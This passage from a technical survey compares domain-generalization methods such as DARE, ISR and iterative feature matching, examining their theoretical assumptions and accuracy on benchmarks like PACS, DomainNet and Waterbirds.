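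This is hard to see from the formula because $\lVert\Sigma_b\rVert/\xi$ is large. If the shifts vary in 100 directions and at least one direction is invariant, the eigenvalues have 100 gaps between the largest and zero. The smallest gap is at most a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, so the ratio is at least 100. For any $E$ below 100, $\sqrt{r/E}$ is more than 0.1, so the product is more than 10. Adding environments may well help below the threshold, especially if the missing directions vary little, but this proof doesn't show that it does.

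These results all assume unlimited data in each domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a finite-sample result for a setting where unlabelled test images are available, so DARE can whiten with the test domain's own covariance. The number of images this result requires from each domain grows with the square of the number of features. That square is about 4.2 million for a ResNet-50, while DomainNet has fewer than 600,000 images in total. In their experiments, this version of DARE didn't beat methods designed to adapt to unlabelled test data, and they suggest that too few samples may be the reason.

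### Results on four benchmarks

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared DARE with four other ways of fitting a linear classifier to the same frozen ERM features. One of them, reweighted ERM, gives less weight to images from larger domains so that all domains count equally. The table shows averages over the test domains, computed from the accuracy the paper reports for each.

| Average accuracy | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | DARE |
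|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 40.2% | 42.4% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.7% |

Domain-adjusted regression beats ERM by about three points on each of the four Office-Home domains. Its VLCS results vary by domain, with a gain of 2.4 points on the SUN09 photographs and a loss of 3.6 points on the LabelMe photographs.

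All five methods used the same features within each trial, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used paired $t$-tests at a 10% significance level. By these tests, DARE was the best method on 8 of the 18 test domains and beat ERM on another four. If the methods were equally good, about two of the 18 comparisons with ERM would favour DARE by chance. DARE's overall advantage over ERM is therefore probably real, although each test had only three trials.

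It is less clear that DARE beats *well-tuned* ERM. To save computation, the DARE evaluation used only five random hyperparameter combinations per trial, compared with 20 in the original DomainBed study, so its scores are not directly comparable with published ones. DARE's 84.9% on PACS is slightly below the 85.5% that ERM reached in DomainBed. DARE's gains are also smaller than the roughly seven points that ERM++ added on Office-Home and DomainNet, partly through better pretrained weights. DARE could run on ERM++ features, but there appear to be no published results for that combination.

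DARE averages the loss within each domain before combining the domains, which reweights the training data. This reweighting alone accounts for about four-fifths of DARE's gain over ERM on DomainNet and a third of its gain on Office-Home. Reweighting matters more on DomainNet because the domains differ greatly in size. Photographs and quick drawings make up more than half of the images, so they dominate a classifier fitted to the pooled data.

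Whitening and the constraint both seem to contribute to the rest of the gain. Accuracy fell in almost all cases when Rosenfeld and colleagues left out the whitening, and it also fell when they left out the constraint. The strength of the penalty that enforces the constraint hardly mattered once it was at least 1, so DARE needs little tuning.

The DARE experiments didn't test whether whitening has to be done separately for each domain. Holstege and colleagues whitened all the training data together and raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. Some of DARE's gain could likewise come from whitening that isn't specific to each domain. The classifiers in the DARE experiments typically reached their highest validation accuracy within five passes through the data, when a feature's scale can still affect how quickly the classifier learns to use it. Comparing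 DARE with a version that uses one whitening matrix for all domains would show how much the domain-specific adjustment adds.

### IRM and GroupDRO on frozen features

IRM and GroupDRO do much better on DomainNet when they train only the last layer. *DART* (2023) lists accuracies for whole-network training on each domain.

| Accuracy on DomainNet | IRM, whole network | IRM, frozen features | GroupDRO, whole network | GroupDRO, frozen features |
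|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 48.5% | 60.9% | 47.2% | 57.8% |
| Paintings | 38.3% | 47.6% | 33.8% | 45.3% |
| Photographs | 48.2% | 61.9% | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Average of all six domains | 33.9% | 42.0% | 33.3% | 40.2% |

The two sets of results come from different hyperparameter searches, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of about 7 to 14 points. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that IRM and GroupDRO either learn worse features than ERM or are harder to optimize in a deep network. Freezing ERM's features avoids the first problem and greatly reduces the second.

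They also say that these methods now "consistently outperform ERM", which is a little too strong. IRM had a higher mean than ERM on 13 of the 18 test domains and GroupDRO on 12, but both did worse than ERM on some domains of PACS and VLCS.

IRM's gains probably don't come from invariance either. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of reweighted ERM's on all six DomainNet domains, and it tended to fall when Rosenfeld and colleagues increased the invariance penalty. They conclude that most of the benefit came from weighting the domains equally. Concentrating on the worst domain, as GroupDRO does, reduced accuracy on DomainNet by 1.7 points compared with reweighted ERM.

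This also changes the comparison with DomainBed. Its training code draws the same number of images from each domain at every step, so its ERM baseline is already reweighted. ERM on pooled frozen features is a weaker baseline because it doesn't weight the domains equally. IRM has no clear advantage over reweighted ERM, the fairer comparison, on any of the four datasets.

A later comparison is consistent with this. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) tests several methods on frozen ERM features, citing the DARE paper as its reason for using them.

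| Average accuracy on frozen features | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita | 69.2% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| DomainNet | 33.5% | 22.7% | 30.9% | 33.5% |

The methods perform almost equally on the first four datasets. On DomainNet, IRM is about 11 points behind ERM, even though the researchers selected models using data from the test domain, which should have helped them find good settings.

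The set-up was harder than in the DARE paper. The networks produced only 32 or 64 features to distinguish DomainNet's 345 classes, and the classifier was a small neural network instead of a linear one. Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, lowered the learning rate until IRM converged reliably. IRM can therefore still fail on frozen features if the remaining optimization problem is difficult.

*Weighted Risk Invariance* doesn't include DARE in its comparison. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of DARE on these benchmarks, so the evidence for its gains still comes from the paper that introduced it.

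### Newer methods based on covariances

Several newer methods also use second-order statistics, meaning variances and covariances, but none has a guarantee that covers a substantially new domain.

*Moment Alignment* introduces a method that makes the first and second derivatives of the loss, taken with respect to the final classifier's weights, similar across domains. For logistic regression, the second derivatives are weighted averages of products of features, so matching them is closely related to matching covariances. The method computes these derivatives exactly, whereas earlier methods approximated them. On DomainBed datasets, it is as accurate as the best methods it was compared with.

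The method's bound on test loss shrinks as the derivatives become more alike, but it assumes that the test domain is a mixture of the training domains. A classifier's loss on such a mixture cannot exceed its loss on the worst training domain, even without any alignment. The paper defends the assumption on the grounds that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. But DomainBed tests have only three to five training domains, and a test domain of sketches, for example, is not a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons.

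Holstege and colleagues prove a theorem about pooled whitening in a synthetic model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. In their simulation, the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. With the simulation's settings, the theorem implies that the core feature gets about 46 times as much weight as the spurious one, after allowing for their different scales.

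Ordinary least squares would give the two features these weights with unlimited data. The weights favour the core feature because it predicts better in training. In the toy regression of Arjovsky and colleagues, the spurious feature predicted better, and least squares relied on it almost entirely. Whitening thus removes a bias towards features with high variance, but it doesn't identify which features are invariant.

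Whitening can also improve deep feature reweighting. Holstege and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. They attribute this to deep feature reweighting already relying less on high-variance features on those two datasets.

The closest recent relative of DARE is CPCNet, which an earlier version of *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* called CPCANet. It looks for one set of perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated in every training domain, while allowing the variances to differ between domains. With a ResNet-50, it works as follows:

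1. Reduce the network's 2,048 features to 256 and compute their covariance in each domain.
2. Take three gradient steps towards a common set of directions, with step sizes chosen by a small network.
3. Penalize any correlations that remain between those directions.
4. Use the features along the common directions to rescale and shift the original 2,048 features, then classify the result.

All of CPCNet's layers train together, so the features can change to fit the common directions. DARE would benefit from such features, since Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the constant $B$ in their worst-case theorem is zero when the domains share these directions and DARE averages their whitening matrices. But CPCNet doesn't whiten each domain or remove directions that vary, so DARE's theorems don't apply to it. The main text of the CPCNet paper contains no theorem about unseen domains.

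| ResNet-50, average accuracy | ERM | CPCNet |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| VLCS | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Office-Home | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| All four | 68.7% | 69.5% |

A variant that avoids computing covariances averages 69.2%. RDM, an existing method, reached 69.4% in the same comparison, and the paper describes its improvements as "relatively modest in some settings". Some of the gain over ERM may come from the small networks CPCNet adds to rescale and shift the features, rather than from the common directions. Testing those networks without the covariance penalty would separate the two effects.

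## Do the features of trained networks meet the assumptions?

The features of trained networks mostly don't meet the assumptions, but some of the violations matter little. Network features can't be exactly Gaussian, but this hardly affects the proofs. Having too few environments is much more serious, because ISR-Mean then has no guarantee. The published evidence on several other assumptions is indirect.

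### Enough environments

The group benchmarks have two training environments, and the domain benchmarks have three to five. The number of environments limits how many spurious directions a method can find from the class means, and nobody knows how many there are among a ResNet-50's 2,048 features.

| Benchmark | Training environments | Classes | Most directions ISR-Mean can find | Most directions ISR-Multiclass can find |
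|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CelebA | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PACS | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Office-Home | 3 | 65 | 2 | 130 |
| DomainNet | 5 | 345 | 4 | 1,380 |

The last column is $(E-1)k$, which the proof by Wang and colleagues requires to be at least $d_s$. The method can find that many directions only if each class shifts in its own direction from one domain to the next. If turning a photograph into a sketch moves every class the same way, DomainNet's 345 classes reveal no more directions than a single class would, and its large value in the table overstates what the method can find. The class means also have to be accurate, and Office-Home has only about 60 images per class and domain to estimate them from. That is close to the 56 images of waterbirds on land that made the Waterbirds estimate so noisy.

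Iterative feature matching should need fewer environments, but its theorem leaves out the constants. Chen and colleagues estimate, from a rough count of equations and unknowns, that matching all environments at once requires more than $d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the total number of features and $r$ the number of invariant ones. With 2,048 features and three environments, at least 683 features would have to be invariant. The iterative version improves on this by using a new batch of environments in each round, but three environments are barely enough for one batch.

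The counts would matter less if the true number of spurious directions were small. Chen and colleagues think differences in style are probably high-dimensional, but they did not measure this. The method in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* also assumes that an attribute such as background generally occupies more than one direction. It removes one direction at a time and uses statistical tests to decide when to stop.

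The standard benchmarks have too few domains to answer the question for domain means. The means of six domains differ along at most five directions, even if adding more domains would reveal others. Measuring $d_s$ would require a dataset with far more domains, such as some of those in WILDS.

On the group benchmarks, removing one direction from the features could be nearly enough, although the theorem would require many more environments. The background has only two values, land and water, and the test set contains the same two. If the average waterbird on land differs from the average waterbird on water by a vector $v$, then removing the direction of $v$ makes those averages equal, even if backgrounds vary in many other ways. A linear classifier would then give waterbirds the same average score on both backgrounds.

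Even after ISR-Mean, the ERM networks on Waterbirds were almost 12 percentage points less accurate on the worst group than on average. This gap may remain because the background shifts landbirds and waterbirds along different vectors, because the estimate of $v$ is poor, or because Wang and colleagues shrank the direction instead of removing it. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

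### Gaussian features in linear directions

A ResNet-50's last-layer features are averages of nonnegative activations, so they can't follow a Gaussian distribution exactly. This matters little for ISR, because it finds the spurious directions from means or covariances alone, and the algebra is the same for any distribution whose means and covariances exist. After the projection, the classifier can't use the spurious features, however they are distributed.

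The Gaussian assumption matters in the last step, where it makes logistic regression the best possible classifier on the invariant features. With other distributions, a curved boundary might do better, so the method could lose some accuracy while remaining invariant.

DARE's theorem requires Gaussian features only for classification. Rosenfeld and colleagues found in simulations that its classification formula still held approximately when the features were not Gaussian but were independent and symmetric around zero.

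The linearity assumption matters more. Experiments with deep feature reweighting and DARE showed that a linear classifier can do very well on frozen features, but this doesn't imply that changing the background adds the same vector to the features of every bird image.

*Removing Spurious Concepts* assumes that the spurious and useful features occupy separate linear subspaces, but notes that this may not hold, because training could have mixed the two or discarded one. It also points out that the last layer of a two-class network can't use nonlinear information about the spurious attribute. This is reassuring if the network encodes the background separately from the bird, but less so if the background changes how strongly the network responds to the bird.

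Suppose one feature averages 1.5 for waterbirds on water and 0.5 for waterbirds on land, while landbirds average −1.5 on land and −0.5 on water. The sign of the feature identifies the bird on either background, with a smaller margin when the background is unusual for that bird. But the waterbird average changes with the background, so ISR-Mean treats the feature as spurious. Removing it would also remove information about the bird. This can't happen in the linear model, where invariant and spurious features always have separate directions. In practice, Wang and colleagues shrink the direction rather than remove it, which loses less of that information.

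The model also requires the features to span all their dimensions, but Wang and colleagues note that a trained network's features usually don't. This does no harm if the algorithm removes the directions that vary and keeps the rest, because a direction in which nothing varies can't affect the predictions. It could hurt the original version, which keeps a fixed number of low-eigenvalue directions and might keep ones with no variation in place of useful ones.

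Long training can create a different problem. If neural collapse gave all the training images of a class identical features, the average waterbird features would be the same on land and on water, and every class covariance would be zero. Neither version of ISR would then have anything to remove, but the background could still shift the features of test images, which the network wasn't trained on.

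Collapse can't have been complete in the ISR experiments, since ISR-Mean clearly improved the ERM networks. Early stopping probably helped prevent it. But even partial collapse would make the background's effect look smaller in the training images than it is. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding on CelebA that refitting works better on minority examples the network hasn't already fitted. Frozen CLIP features avoid this problem.

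### Exactly invariant features

The theorems for ISR and iterative matching assume that some features have exactly the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. A method must tell these features apart from spurious ones that only look stable.

*A Constrained Bayesian Approach to Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from the one behind ISR, shows how difficult this can be. In its example, each environment's spurious mean $\mu_e$ is a random vector in $d_s$ dimensions. The paper builds a new feature by adding up the training environments' spurious means and projecting the spurious features $z_e$ onto the sum:

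$$s = \Big(\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}\Big)^{\!\top} z_e .$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the positive class in training environment $e$ has a mean $s$ of roughly $\lVert\mu_e\rVert^2$, which is about the same across training environments. The feature $s$ predicts the label well in all of them and looks invariant, but in a new environment its mean is close to zero.

For example, suppose there are 2,000 spurious features, four training environments, spurious means of length about 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.25. A classifier that uses only $s$ is then right about 98% of the time in each training environment, but about half the time in a new environment with its own random mean.

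ISR-Mean would not remove this feature. If the four means are perpendicular to each other and equally long, their sum is perpendicular to every difference between them, so ISR-Mean keeps it. ISR-Cov can't detect the feature either, because the covariances in this example don't change.

With enough examples, a statistical test could detect that $s$ isn't perfectly stable. Wang, Yuan and colleagues prove that no test can do so reliably when each environment has far fewer than $\sigma^2 d_s/E$ examples, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the spurious features. That threshold is about 31 examples here, and a few thousand would be plenty to detect the instability.

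However, this calculation assumes that the invariant features are exactly invariant. In the supplementary material, Wang, Yuan and colleagues explain that learned features are not, because a network estimates them from finite data. Even those that correspond to something invariant will differ slightly between environments. A test that rejected every detectable difference would reject these features too, so it has to tolerate some difference, and spurious features within that tolerance will pass.

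If the tolerance has to be at least about $d_s/n$, with $n$ examples per environment, the threshold rises to $\sigma^2 d_s^2/E$. In the example, this raises the threshold from 31 to 62,500 examples per environment, more than the 9,991 images in all of PACS. Searching through many candidate features requires still more examples, because the test can make a mistake on each one.

The example is a worst case in one respect, since real domains don't have to differ in 2,000 independent random ways. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also note that Chen and colleagues' logarithmic result applies to a different data model. Still, the two formulas show that an apparently minor departure from exact invariance can have a large effect.

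The effect of a slight departure from ISR-Mean's assumptions depends on the size of the spurious shift. In the earlier two-feature example, the positive class had means $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$. If the invariant mean in the first environment drifts to 1.1, the means differ by $(0.1, 2)$ and ISR-Mean keeps the direction $(2, -0.1)$, which is almost purely invariant. In a new environment with an invariant mean of 1, the classifier would do worse than chance only if the spurious mean exceeded 20. But if the spurious means had differed by only 0.1, the same drift would have given the two features equal weights with opposite signs, and a spurious mean above 1 would be enough to push the classifier below chance.

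ISR-Cov can make a worse mistake because it ranks directions by how much their variance changes. If an invariant feature's variance goes from 1 to 1.5 while a spurious feature's goes from 1 to 1.3, ISR-Cov removes the invariant feature first. Iterative matching can also confuse invariant and spurious features. No learned direction will match perfectly, so Chen and colleagues accept a projection once the remaining mismatch is small enough. A strict tolerance discards useful features and a loose one keeps spurious features, and the theorem doesn't specify where to set the tolerance for real data.

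### Approximately shared features

Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024) argue in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features* that real features don't divide cleanly into invariant and spurious ones. In their model, each feature has a weight for predicting the label, and this weight can vary randomly between environments. The weight is constant for invariant features, varies a little around a stable average for approximately shared features, and varies a lot around zero for environmental features.

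This changes which features are worth keeping. Suppose a feature has variance 1, and its weight has mean $\theta$ and variance $\lambda$ across environments. In a new environment, using the average weight $\theta$ adds $\lambda$ to the expected squared error, while ignoring the feature adds $\theta^2 + \lambda$. Keeping the feature is therefore better on average unless $\theta$ is zero, however large $\lambda$ is. IRM's constraint would rule out the feature whenever $\lambda$ is positive, because its best weight would differ between environments. Excluding it is a reasonable precaution against an adversary, but raises the expected error by $\theta^2$ if new domains resemble the old ones.

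Zhong and colleagues built a network, ProjectionNet, that separates its features into the three kinds, and tested it on unseen domains with and without the approximately shared features.

| Average accuracy on unseen domains | ERM | ProjectionNet, invariant features only | ProjectionNet, with approximately shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 70.4% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| PACS | 85.2% | 81.6% | 81.0% |
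| Terra Incognita | 47.9% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| VLCS | 78.6% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Adding the approximately shared features changed accuracy by less than one point on every dataset, raising it on two and lowering it on two. These results don't show that keeping them helps on a new domain. Zhong and colleagues' theory is mainly about a different task, in which the learner also has some labelled examples from the new domain and can adjust the weights.

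### Similar covariances in the test domain

DARE allows the feature distribution to differ between domains, but it requires the average of the training domains' whitening matrices to suit the test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this by comparing that average, $\hat W$, with the test domain's own whitening matrix, $W$. They measured the error as $\lVert \hat W - W\rVert_F^2 / \lVert W\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

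They also fitted the best linear classifier for each domain separately and measured the cosine similarity between the domains' weights, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction. The table shows these similarities averaged over the test domains, and also lists DARE's gain in accuracy over ERM.

| Dataset | Whitening error, lowest to highest | Similarity without whitening | Similarity with whitening | DARE's gain over ERM |
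|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.019–0.040 | 0.63 | 0.69 | +3.2 points |
| PACS | 0.016–0.217 | 0.81 | 0.90 | +1.0 points |
| VLCS | 0.029–0.094 | 0.27 | 0.65 | −0.2 points |

Because the errors are squared, an error of 0.04 means that the difference is a fifth as large as the matrix itself. For sketches in PACS, which have the largest error at 0.217, the difference is nearly half as large as the matrix. DARE still scored 1.8 points above ERM on sketches, although such a large error might be expected to harm it. It did worst relative to ERM on the LabelMe photographs in VLCS, where the error was only 0.039.

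A more serious weakness of the measure is that directions with almost no variance automatically get similar variance estimates in every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues shift every covariance estimate towards the identity matrix, which raises the estimated variance of these directions to about 0.1. They also dominate the measure, because whitening multiplies them by the largest factors.

Suppose that only 50 of the 2,048 directions vary noticeably, with variance 1 in the training domains and 5 in the test domain. The reported error would be below 0.001, but DARE's adjustment would leave the features in those directions more than twice as large as they should be, which exceeds the worst-case theorem's limit on whitening errors. Real features may behave much better, but a small reported error doesn't establish that the theorem applies.

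If DARE's model were exactly right and the data unlimited, the similarity after whitening would be 1. The measured values of 0.65 to 0.90 could fall short of 1 because the model is wrong or because fitting 2,048 weights to a few thousand images is noisy.

The increase might not come from adjusting each domain separately, either. Suppose two domains have identical covariances, with one feature having standard deviation 10 and the other 0.1. If the best weights on the original features are $(0.1, 1)$ in one domain and $(0.1, -1)$ in the other, their cosine similarity is −0.98. Whitening both domains with the same matrix changes the weights to $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ and raises their similarity to 0.98, without changing the predictions.

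Larger increases in similarity also didn't come with larger gains in accuracy. Whitening increased the similarity of the domains' classifiers most on VLCS, where DARE gained no accuracy, and least on Office-Home, where DARE gained the most. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that making the classifiers more alike doesn't guarantee better predictions on a new domain.

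Accuracy dropped when Rosenfeld and colleagues left out the whitening or the constraint, which is more direct evidence that these adjustments are useful. Guessing the test domain's mean gave poor results, which also suggests that means differ a lot between domains, as ISR-Mean requires. They expect that whitening could hurt under much larger shifts, so its success on these benchmarks is not evidence about more extreme domains.

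ISR-Cov and iterative matching need covariances to differ between environments, because they use those differences to identify spurious features. DARE instead needs the test domain's covariance to be close to those of the training domains. The small whitening errors therefore seem to favour DARE and to be discouraging for the other two. But DARE's covariances pool all the classes, while ISR-Cov and iterative matching use covariances within a class, which could vary more.

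### Which failures remove the guarantee?

The same failure can be fatal to one method and irrelevant to another.

| If this assumption fails | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov | Iterative feature matching | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough environments | Guarantee lost | Two are enough | Guarantee lost | Worst-case theorem still holds, under stricter conditions |
| Gaussian features | Harmless to invariance | Harmless to invariance | Harmless to the matching | Harmless for regression; formula only approximate for classification |
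| Separate linear directions for invariant and spurious features | Guarantee lost | Guarantee lost | Guarantee lost | Not assumed, but each domain's distortion must be linear |
| Exactly invariant features | Small effect if spurious means differ enough | May remove the wrong feature | Depends on the tolerance | Not assumed, but the hidden features must predict the label in the same way everywhere |
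| The required pattern of covariances | None required | Guarantee lost | Guarantee lost | Guarantee lost |

The first-row entry for DARE refers to its worst-case theorem, which doesn't require a minimum number of domains but does assume that whitening errors are limited in the directions DARE keeps. With fewer training domains, DARE keeps more directions, and the test domain's whitening errors must be limited in all of them. DARE's other theorem, on recovering the best invariant predictor, does require enough domains.

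Iterative matching assumes that covariances are randomly perturbed in each environment. The differences between the domains in PACS are not random in this way. For example, cartoons and sketches both rely on outlines, so features that respond to outlines could have similar covariances in both. Matching those two domains would then keep these features even if they predicted the label differently in photographs.

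## Do the benchmarks contain the shifts the theorems guard against?

Most of the domain benchmarks don't seem to contain these shifts. The theorems guard against a new environment where the relation between spurious features and the label reverses. A sketch of a dog lacks the colour and texture that dogs had in photographs, but it doesn't usually have the colour and texture of horses instead. ERM can do well on such a test without separating invariant features from spurious ones. It is harder to say how often reversals happen outside specially built datasets.

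### When ERM must fail

Chen and colleagues proved that an accurate classifier can do no better than guessing in a new environment. They pair each training environment with a test environment that differs only in the sign of its spurious mean. If grass went with cows in the training environment, it goes just as strongly with camels in the test environment. Their theorem covers any linear classifier that has an accuracy of at least

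$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\min(\sigma_c,\sigma_s)}\right)$$

in every training environment, when there are at most $d_s$ of them. Such a classifier is wrong at least half the time in every flipped environment. Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of the invariant features, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the fixed part of the spurious noise, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

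The proof splits a linear classifier's average score for the positive class into an invariant part and a spurious part. The invariant part can't be large relative to the noise, so a classifier this accurate must get at least half its average score from the spurious part. Flipping the spurious mean changes the sign of that part, so the total falls to zero or below.

If the spurious features are at least as noisy as the invariant ones, the accuracy condition amounts to doubling the signal-to-noise ratio of the invariant features.

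| Best accuracy from invariant features alone | Training accuracy at which the theorem applies |
|---|---|
| 54% | 58% |
| 69% | 84% |
| 84% | 98% |
| 95% | 99.95% |

Chen and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because spurious features usually far outnumber invariant ones and so carry most of the signal. In that case, the threshold is only slightly above 50%. But if shape alone identified the animals in a benchmark 95% of the time, the theorem would not apply to a classifier with 99% training accuracy.

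ERM can also fail without meeting the condition. In the earlier example with one invariant and one spurious feature, the least-squares classifier is 92% accurate in the weaker training environment, below the 98% the condition requires. Flipping the spurious feature's means still reduces its accuracy to 8% in one environment and 50% in the other.

That example has two environments and only one spurious feature, so having more than $d_s$ environments doesn't protect ERM. The proof never uses the limit on the number of environments. It depends on whether some combination of spurious features favours the correct label in every environment. Such a combination always exists with $d_s$ or fewer environments and linearly independent spurious means. With more environments, whether one exists depends on the means. If the means point in random directions, there is still an even chance that one exists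 with twice as many environments as spurious features. If grass goes with cows in every country, ERM can rely on grass however many countries it trains on.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with an experiment on Colored MNIST. Accuracy on the reversed domain stayed very different from the median after adding a training domain where colour predicted the label in the usual direction, but was much closer to it after adding one where colour was already reversed.

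### How strong the shift has to be

The theorem assumes a complete reversal, so it doesn't conflict with the good results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported for ERM in DomainBed. Milder shifts have very different effects. The table adds two of them to the earlier results for the two-feature example, where the spurious mean is 3 in one training environment and 1 in the other. Each classifier gives the invariant feature a weight of 1.

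| Weight on the spurious feature | Average training accuracy | New spurious mean 0.9 | New spurious mean 0 | New spurious mean −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 86% | 84% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| 1 | 96% | 91% | 76% | 8% |

When the correlation weakens to 0.9, the classifiers that rely on the spurious feature still do better than the invariant predictor. When the correlation disappears, the least-squares classifier in the last row loses 20 points but remains far better than chance. It does worse than the invariant predictor only when the spurious mean is below about 0.41. As long as the mean is positive, giving the feature a little weight is better than ignoring it.

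Going from photographs to sketches is probably more like a correlation disappearing than reversing. Rosenfeld and colleagues' measurements of classifier similarity support this. In the two-feature example, the best weights are $(1, 3)$ before a flip and $(1, -3)$ after it, so their cosine similarity is −0.8. Between real domains, the average similarity was positive on all three datasets, even before whitening. These averages are noisy and could hide a few features that reverse, but they rule out a reversal of most of what the classifiers use.

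When researchers build a reversal into the data, ERM fails as predicted. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results on two other datasets built like Colored MNIST, one from simple shapes and one from CelebA photographs. In the reversed domain, ERM scored 13.8% on the shapes and 16.8% on the photographs. IRM did little better, at 14.5% and 20.4%. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and disagreed 98% of the time in testing. ERM's accuracy fell to 14%, while a classifier that used only shape stayed near 85%.

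### Covariate shift and posterior drift

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) distinguishes two ways in which environments can differ. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A move from photographs to sketches is a covariate shift, because a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". Under *concept shift*, also called *posterior drift*, the probability of each label given the input changes, as when two people rate the same film review differently.

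The linear Gaussian model contains posterior drift. With equally common classes, the log-odds of the positive class given all the features are

$$\frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{2\mu_e^\top z_e}{\sigma_e^2},$$

and the second term depends on the environment. If the spurious mean $\mu_e$ changes sign, the same values of the spurious features count as evidence for the opposite label. Benchmarks like PACS appear to lack this premise.

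However, ERM can fail even when the only shift is covariate shift. Waterbirds has essentially no posterior drift, because the bird in the photograph determines the label, yet ERM does badly on waterbirds over land. One reason is that the network's features may not identify every bird clearly. In training, 85% of the birds over water are waterbirds, so "waterbird" is a good guess for an unclear bird over water. In the test set, where half of all landbirds appear over water, that guess is right only about 22% of the time. A covariate shift in the images can therefore become posterior drift in the features. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) similarly concludes from information theory that, even under pure covariate shift, the learned features can include spurious information or miss useful information.

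### Giving ERM information about the domain

*Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, argues that researchers have mostly found ERM hard to beat on data with covariate shift, and that under posterior drift, a version of ERM that uses information about the domain does better. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues), apparently a later version of the same paper, gives the theory and experiments.

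*Domain-informed ERM* gives the classifier a description $m$ of the domain as an extra input, both in training and at test time. The description might be a profile of the person who supplied the labels, or a sample of unlabelled data from the domain. Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest possible error rate without this description and $R_{\text{DI}}$ the lowest possible with it. Zhu and colleagues prove that

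$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; P(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}).$$

Here $f_{\text{pool}}$ is the best classifier without the description, $f_{\text{DI}}$ is the best classifier with it, and $\gamma(x,m)$ is the gap in probability between the two most likely labels given the description. Domain information therefore helps most when it often changes the best prediction and makes the new prediction confident.

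They also prove a simpler bound. If the gap is always at least $\gamma$, and two randomly drawn descriptions lead to different best labels for the same input with probability at least $\epsilon$, then domain information lowers the error rate by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$.

For example, suppose two equally large groups of people label sentences as positive or negative. The groups favour the same label for 60% of sentences and opposite labels for the other 40%, and each person follows their group's preference 90% of the time. A classifier that receives the labeller's group as input is wrong 10% of the time. Without that input, it can do no better than chance on the disputed sentences, so it is wrong 26% of the time overall. Including the group reduces the error by 16 percentage points, twice the 8 points that the simpler bound guarantees.

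When a single classifier is best in every domain, a description of the domain can't lower the best possible error. Zhu and colleagues believe that PACS meets this condition. A description can still help a model that is too simple to represent the best classifier. They give an example in which the correct threshold on a single input is 1 in one domain and 5 in the other. The inputs of the two domains don't overlap, so one flexible classifier can classify both correctly. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so it needs the description to do the same.

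They tested the theory on three datasets:

- In a sentiment dataset, 1,481 people rated 59,235 training sentences on a five-point scale, with about 40% disagreement. The description was the rater's demographic profile.
- In the Amazon reviews from WILDS, the task was to predict star ratings by 1,334 new reviewers after training on 1,252 others. The description was 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings.
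- On PACS, the description was a short phrase such as "a pencil sketch".

| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, fine-tuned BERT | 49.1% | 48.1% | 49.1% | 48.4% | 90.5% |
| Amazon, published WILDS results | 72.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 71.1% | – |
| Amazon, newer language model | 72.2% | – | – | – | 73.4% |
| PACS, small frozen CLIP | 95.0% | – | – | – | 95.4% |
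| PACS, large frozen CLIP | 98.6% | – | – | – | 98.6% |

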